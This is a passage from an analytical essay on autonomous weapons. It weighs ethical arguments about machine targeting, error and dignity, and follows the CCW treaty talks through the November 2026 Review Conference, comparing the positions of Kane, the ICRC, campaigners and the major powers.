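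Sparrow replied that Arkin underestimates how much a robot would have to understand. It must recognise, for instance, that men in some places carry rifles as a matter of honour, or that a tank may be decommissioned and sitting in a playground with children climbing on it. A warship with a hole below the waterline and its whole crew at the pumps may look much the same on radar as one that is ready to fight. Sparrow doubted that a computer could make some of these judgements without human-level general intelligence. This doubt was partly a forecast about technology, and software has improved a great deal since.

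High accuracy can also mislead. If the drone's search area contains 20 army trucks and 980 civilian vehicles, and the software classifies each kind correctly 99% of the time, it will pick out about 20 trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, so about a third of its targets will be wrong. Bo notes that governments have not agreed what accuracy means for these weapons or how much error to tolerate. Kane complained in 2016 that figures on civilian deaths from drone strikes were hard to find, and without such figures nobody can check whether machines do better than people.

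Better machines would nevertheless resolve many of the objections. A drone that never mistook an ambulance for a truck would avoid the problem in the example, and one that reliably recognised surrender would resolve another objection. Bias is harder to fix. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. More data only increased the model's confidence. Still, this is an engineering fault that engineers may find a way to correct.

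The objection from dignity would remain. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that its software reduces people to data points. On this view, the machine wrongs even an enemy soldier it may lawfully kill. But an artillery shell understands nothing either, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it hits. Defenders of the objection can answer that the crew at least decided to attack those people or that place. By that reasoning, the objection applies more clearly to the long drone search than to the ship's gun in the earlier example, whose crew know what is coming and when.

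Sparrow thought critics had underrated the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, and had overstated the theoretical basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves. But he still found that basis strong enough to support a ban.

The principle may also lead to more civilian deaths. If a piloted attack would kill ten civilians and an autonomous one eight, anyone who holds that machines should "under no circumstance" make the decision has to accept the two extra deaths. Kane accepted the premise that machines might make fewer errors, but she did not discuss this consequence.

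### Easier wars and angry operators

She answered the argument about errors by saying that fewer casualties might make governments more willing to use force. She thought keeping soldiers off the battlefield would benefit the attacker's side most, while the harm to civilians on the other side was hard to estimate. Heyns and Human Rights Watch had made similar arguments before her. Better machines would strengthen this argument, because a safer and more effective weapon is more tempting to use.

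Kane's argument and the claim about errors could both be true. If autonomous weapons cut civilian deaths per war by 40%, the number of wars would have to rise by two-thirds to cancel the gain. Kane gave no estimate of either effect, and total civilian deaths could rise or fall. Her argument also counts against piloted drones, long-range missiles and anything else that protects the attacker's soldiers, so it can justify a special rule for autonomous weapons only if they lower the threshold for war further than those do. They might, because one operator could launch many of them at once.

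Kane complicated her position in the 2020 interview. Talking about people who control drones from thousands of kilometres away, she said soldiers try to avoid hitting the wrong target, "but maybe they had a bad day, and feel mad". She added, "Though the drone is not emotional, the person controlling it is." She was describing piloted drones and did not propose replacing their operators. But the remark supports Arkin's case and suggests that having a human decide does not guarantee a good decision.

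Human Rights Watch countered in 2012 that emotions include compassion, which can stop a soldier from firing, and that a dictator whose troops might refuse to shoot at a crowd would have no such worry about robots. How the two effects balance probably depends on the army. Disciplined troops with good commanders may lose more by giving up human judgement than troops who commit atrocities would.

Human failings remain in an attack even without an operator. When the interviewer raised bias in AI, Kane agreed that whoever writes an algorithm has biases that often show in the results, and said that AI is a "black box" for many people. A person who approves each target may not correct for this. Scharf and Bazzy describe "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, and warn that people who confirm targets may accept the software's recommendations uncritically. An officer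 with a few seconds to approve each strike would formally satisfy Kane's principle but leave most of the decision to the machine.

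## 2018 to 2026: the Geneva talks and where Kane, the ICRC, campaigners and military powers differ

Kane gave her New York lecture, published by the Carnegie Council, in May 2018, four years into the Geneva talks. She said a mandate to negotiate a treaty was "very unlikely" that year. Five states had explicitly rejected treaty negotiations at the April meeting, and under the CCW's consensus rule a single state's objection was enough to block them. The Campaign counted 26 states that wanted a ban.

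### What Kane thought the talks needed

Kane spent much of the lecture on practical obstacles. Many delegates lacked the legal or scientific background to argue forcefully, and some countries had no mission in Geneva. She wanted AI scientists, companies and military officers to meet with the diplomats, and money to bring experts from capitals. In an August 2017 letter to the UN, 116 robotics and AI specialists had offered technical advice, but as far as she knew, nobody had taken up the offer. The talks were also short of money, and the first meeting planned for 2017 did not take place because members, chiefly Brazil, had not paid their contributions.

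She also hoped for a bolder chair. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who led the GGE in 2017 and 2018, thought delegates had to understand the problem correctly before they looked at solutions. Kane reported that some states found him too cautious. She suggested that he follow his German predecessor and appoint "friends of the chair", delegates who help with consultations.

Kane dislikes the phrase "killer robots", but it appears in the title of her 2013 article, and its German equivalent is the title of the lecture she gave six months after her New York lecture. An editor or host may have chosen either title.

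### Principles, votes and a draft text

Kane was right about 2018, which ended without a negotiating mandate. In 2019 CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles, which contain no prohibitions. Peys (2025) includes their adoption as a milestone in the timeline in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under the principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Members also agreed that governments should not anthropomorphise the technology, which is close to Kane's complaint about "killer robots".

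The GGE then failed to agree on a report for the 2021 Review Conference, which CCW members hold every five years to review the convention (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*). Its mandates still became a little more ambitious each time. In 2021, members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025).

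Meanwhile, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee called on CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

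The October resolution sent the question back to the CCW, so opponents of a treaty lost less control over it than Kane had expected.

The GGE finished its elements on 4 September 2026. That day Le Poidevin of Reuters quoted diplomats who doubted that the group would agree on anything, given American and Russian opposition. It did agree, but on a weaker text than many members wanted. The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

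In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari finds this wording both detailed and unclear. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the parts operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target and any of several launchers might fire, nobody can say beforehand which parts make up the weapon. Sari points out that states might then have to put sensors and software through a weapons review merely because these could contribute to an autonomous attack.

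The loitering drone in the earlier example clearly fits the definition. The ship's gun is harder to classify because the definition depends on what a system can do. The gun normally destroys missiles, which carry no people, but it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

### The decision of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. Its final session ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, though some accounts give the official closing date, 20 November.

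The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) compares the three main proposals before delegates. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted a new protocol drafted within a year, with 25 days of negotiation. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee handling the subject, proposed a protocol by 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

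A majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little of it survived. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said about closed meetings. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The objection to "including prohibitions and restrictions" is odd because the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

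Under the adopted text, the GGE is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞, which read the final document, the instrument must set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028.

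The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding and whether it will prohibit any weapon that existing law allows. The GGE is to recommend a legal form in its report, and a binding protocol is one option. But the group would have to agree on that recommendation by consensus, and the CCW's members would then have to do the same.

The new mandate still went further than the 2023 one, because the group must now write an instrument instead of listing elements for one. Treaty supporters got the 2028 date they wanted. The United States avoided any commitment to binding rules and got the ten days a year it had sought. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

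Kane's forecast covered only 2018, but it held for another eight years. Her explanation has also held up, since a few states used the consensus rule to block a majority. Her remedies have been less successful. The 2023 mandate, as quoted in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called for "expertise on legal, military, and technological aspects", and a Dutch chair spent three years building a detailed text. The talks remained thinly resourced, and the CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. But ten days of GGE meetings cost only about $349,000, and in 2026 members agreed to pay for one more full-time official. Better-informed delegates and a more active chair probably helped to produce the text, but they could not secure a negotiating mandate because the states blocking one understood the proposal and did not want it.

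### What the ICRC and the Campaign want

In *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), the ICRC argues that because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of a strike, the user must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area where it operates and for as long as it is active. It considers this possible only under strict limits.

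The ICRC would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, for instance because it keeps learning after activation. The second is any weapon designed or used to target people directly. For the second kind, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the wording that the 1997 landmine treaty uses to define anti-personnel mines.

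The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may later fill with civilians again, and a drone already launched would not detect the change. The ICRC would also limit the duration, area and scale of the weapons' use, keep them away from civilians, and require supervisors who can step in and switch them off.

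The ship's gun would pass this test in most circumstances. The drone searching 400 square kilometres of farmland would fail because people live there, even though tanks are a permitted target. The drone might pass if it searched an empty desert with a supervisor and a working radio link.

In that case the drone could lawfully destroy a tank with four people inside, because the ICRC's ban covers weapons that target people directly and this one targets the vehicle. Kane's 2016 principle about life-and-death decisions seems to forbid the same attack. The ICRC's rule is easier to write into a treaty and closer to what navies already do, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity, since the crew still die because a machine chose the target.

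The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The best counterexample may be a sentry gun covering a fenced strip that civilians never enter. Even there, the gun would have to detect when an approaching soldier was surrendering.

The September text includes neither of the ICRC's two prohibitions. A July draft would have banned the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and the ICRC urged governments to keep that paragraph. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final version. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric again called for limits that keep warfare under human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

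The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots agrees with the ICRC about weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Campaign worries that delegates are so absorbed in compliance with existing law that they may neglect meaningful human control as an aim in its own right. The Campaign also cares less than the ICRC about where states negotiate, so long as they start, and thinks one year of negotiations is enough. It began in 2013 with a call for a pre-emptive ban, but its 2026 paper acknowledges that autonomous weapons have reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. It is too late to take the early action Kane recommended on those weapons.

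### The United States, Russia and China

According to Kane, American officials said in 2017 that it was too early for a treaty. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still "not the right time". In 2024, the United States added that governments disagreed about the outcome partly because they did not agree on which weapons they were discussing.

By November 2026 the argument had changed. In the working paper that 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States maintained that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Kane's 2013 case for acting early rebuts only the earlier argument. The flexibility of a non-binding document is an advantage, but it also lets a government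 drop a rule when it becomes inconvenient.

The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not ban any class of weapon, and it lets the Pentagon decide how much judgement is appropriate.

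Russia also prefers discussion and voluntary guidelines, according to Løvold. It was more obstructive in November than the United States, whose proposal at least had an end date. Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and on the last day its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

China's position is further from Kane's than it sounds, because it defines the weapons narrowly. At the April 2018 meeting, China said it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Campaign added it to the list of states calling for a ban. Kane noticed that the ban would cover only use, which would leave China and everyone else free to develop, build and stockpile the weapons. China's position paper for the same meeting named five features of these weapons: they are lethal, no human takes part at any stage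 of the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, an off switch would exempt it, and so would software that stays the same after launch. The ship's gun and the loitering drone would both remain legal. China abstained in the First Committee vote of October 2026.

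### The positions compared

The parties agree most on accountability, at least in general terms. The September text repeats that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and every member of the group accepted it. That does not help with the harder cases, in which no individual seems to be at fault. Kane's entries date from 2014 to 2018, so they should not be read as her view of the 2026 text.

| | Human control | Accountability | Ban or regulation | Forum |
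|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kane | No weapon fired without human intervention (August 2014); no life-and-death decisions by machines (2016) | Must be clear for whoever guides or launches the weapon (August 2014); asked who is accountable without settling it (2016) | "I think it should be outlawed" (August 2014) | Preferred the General Assembly (June 2014); expected opponents to resist a move there (May 2018) |
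| ICRC | Limits on targets, area and time; no civilians present; supervision and an off switch | Users stay accountable and cannot delegate legal judgements | Ban unpredictable and anti-personnel weapons, restrict the rest | A binding treaty, with the CCW as the clearest route in 2026 |
| Campaign | Meaningful human control as an aim in itself | Human Rights Watch, a member, sees a serious gap | Ban anti-personnel weapons, set binding rules on control | Any forum that starts negotiations |
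| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Accepted the September text | Non-binding document | CCW |
| Russia | Accepted the September text | Accepted the September text | Voluntary guidelines | CCW, for discussion only |
| China | Would ban weapons that exclude people entirely (2018) | Accepted the September text | Ban on use of a very narrow class (2018) | CCW protocol (2018) |

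### A treaty without the military powers

After the November decision, Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. The Campaign had already described another route, under Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a protocol. If a majority of the 128 members, at least 65, agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. In August 2026 the Campaign counted 66 members that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

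The margin is thin, and some of the 66 may have meant only negotiations that the major powers also accept. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes a 2025 joint statement in which 42 countries said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW". The 130 countries in the Campaign's larger count support a binding instrument in principle, while the 163 votes in October were for "an instrument", which need not be binding. A majority can call the conference but cannot make any country join the resulting protocol.

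Kane had doubts about this kind of treaty for nuclear weapons. In Auckland in April 2014, she discussed a proposal for willing states to ban them on their own, and asked which nuclear-armed state or ally would join and what anyone would have gained if none did. "Universality is not an expendable standard" for nuclear disarmament, she said, although she granted that a ban would be a strong symbol and that one may have to start somewhere.

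She was not talking about autonomous weapons, but it would be reasonable to infer that she would want the United States, Russia and China inside a treaty on them and would think less of one without those countries. The 日本時事新聞 report makes a similar argument about Japan, which would be bound by such a protocol while its neighbours' weapons would not be covered.

But part of her nuclear argument does not apply to autonomous weapons. She pointed out that the states likely to sign a nuclear ban had already renounced the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their signatures would change little. No earlier treaty stops those states from buying or building autonomous weapons, and many of them could afford to. A treaty among a hundred willing governments would therefore restrict weapons that some of them might otherwise acquire, even if it did nothing about the largest arsenals.
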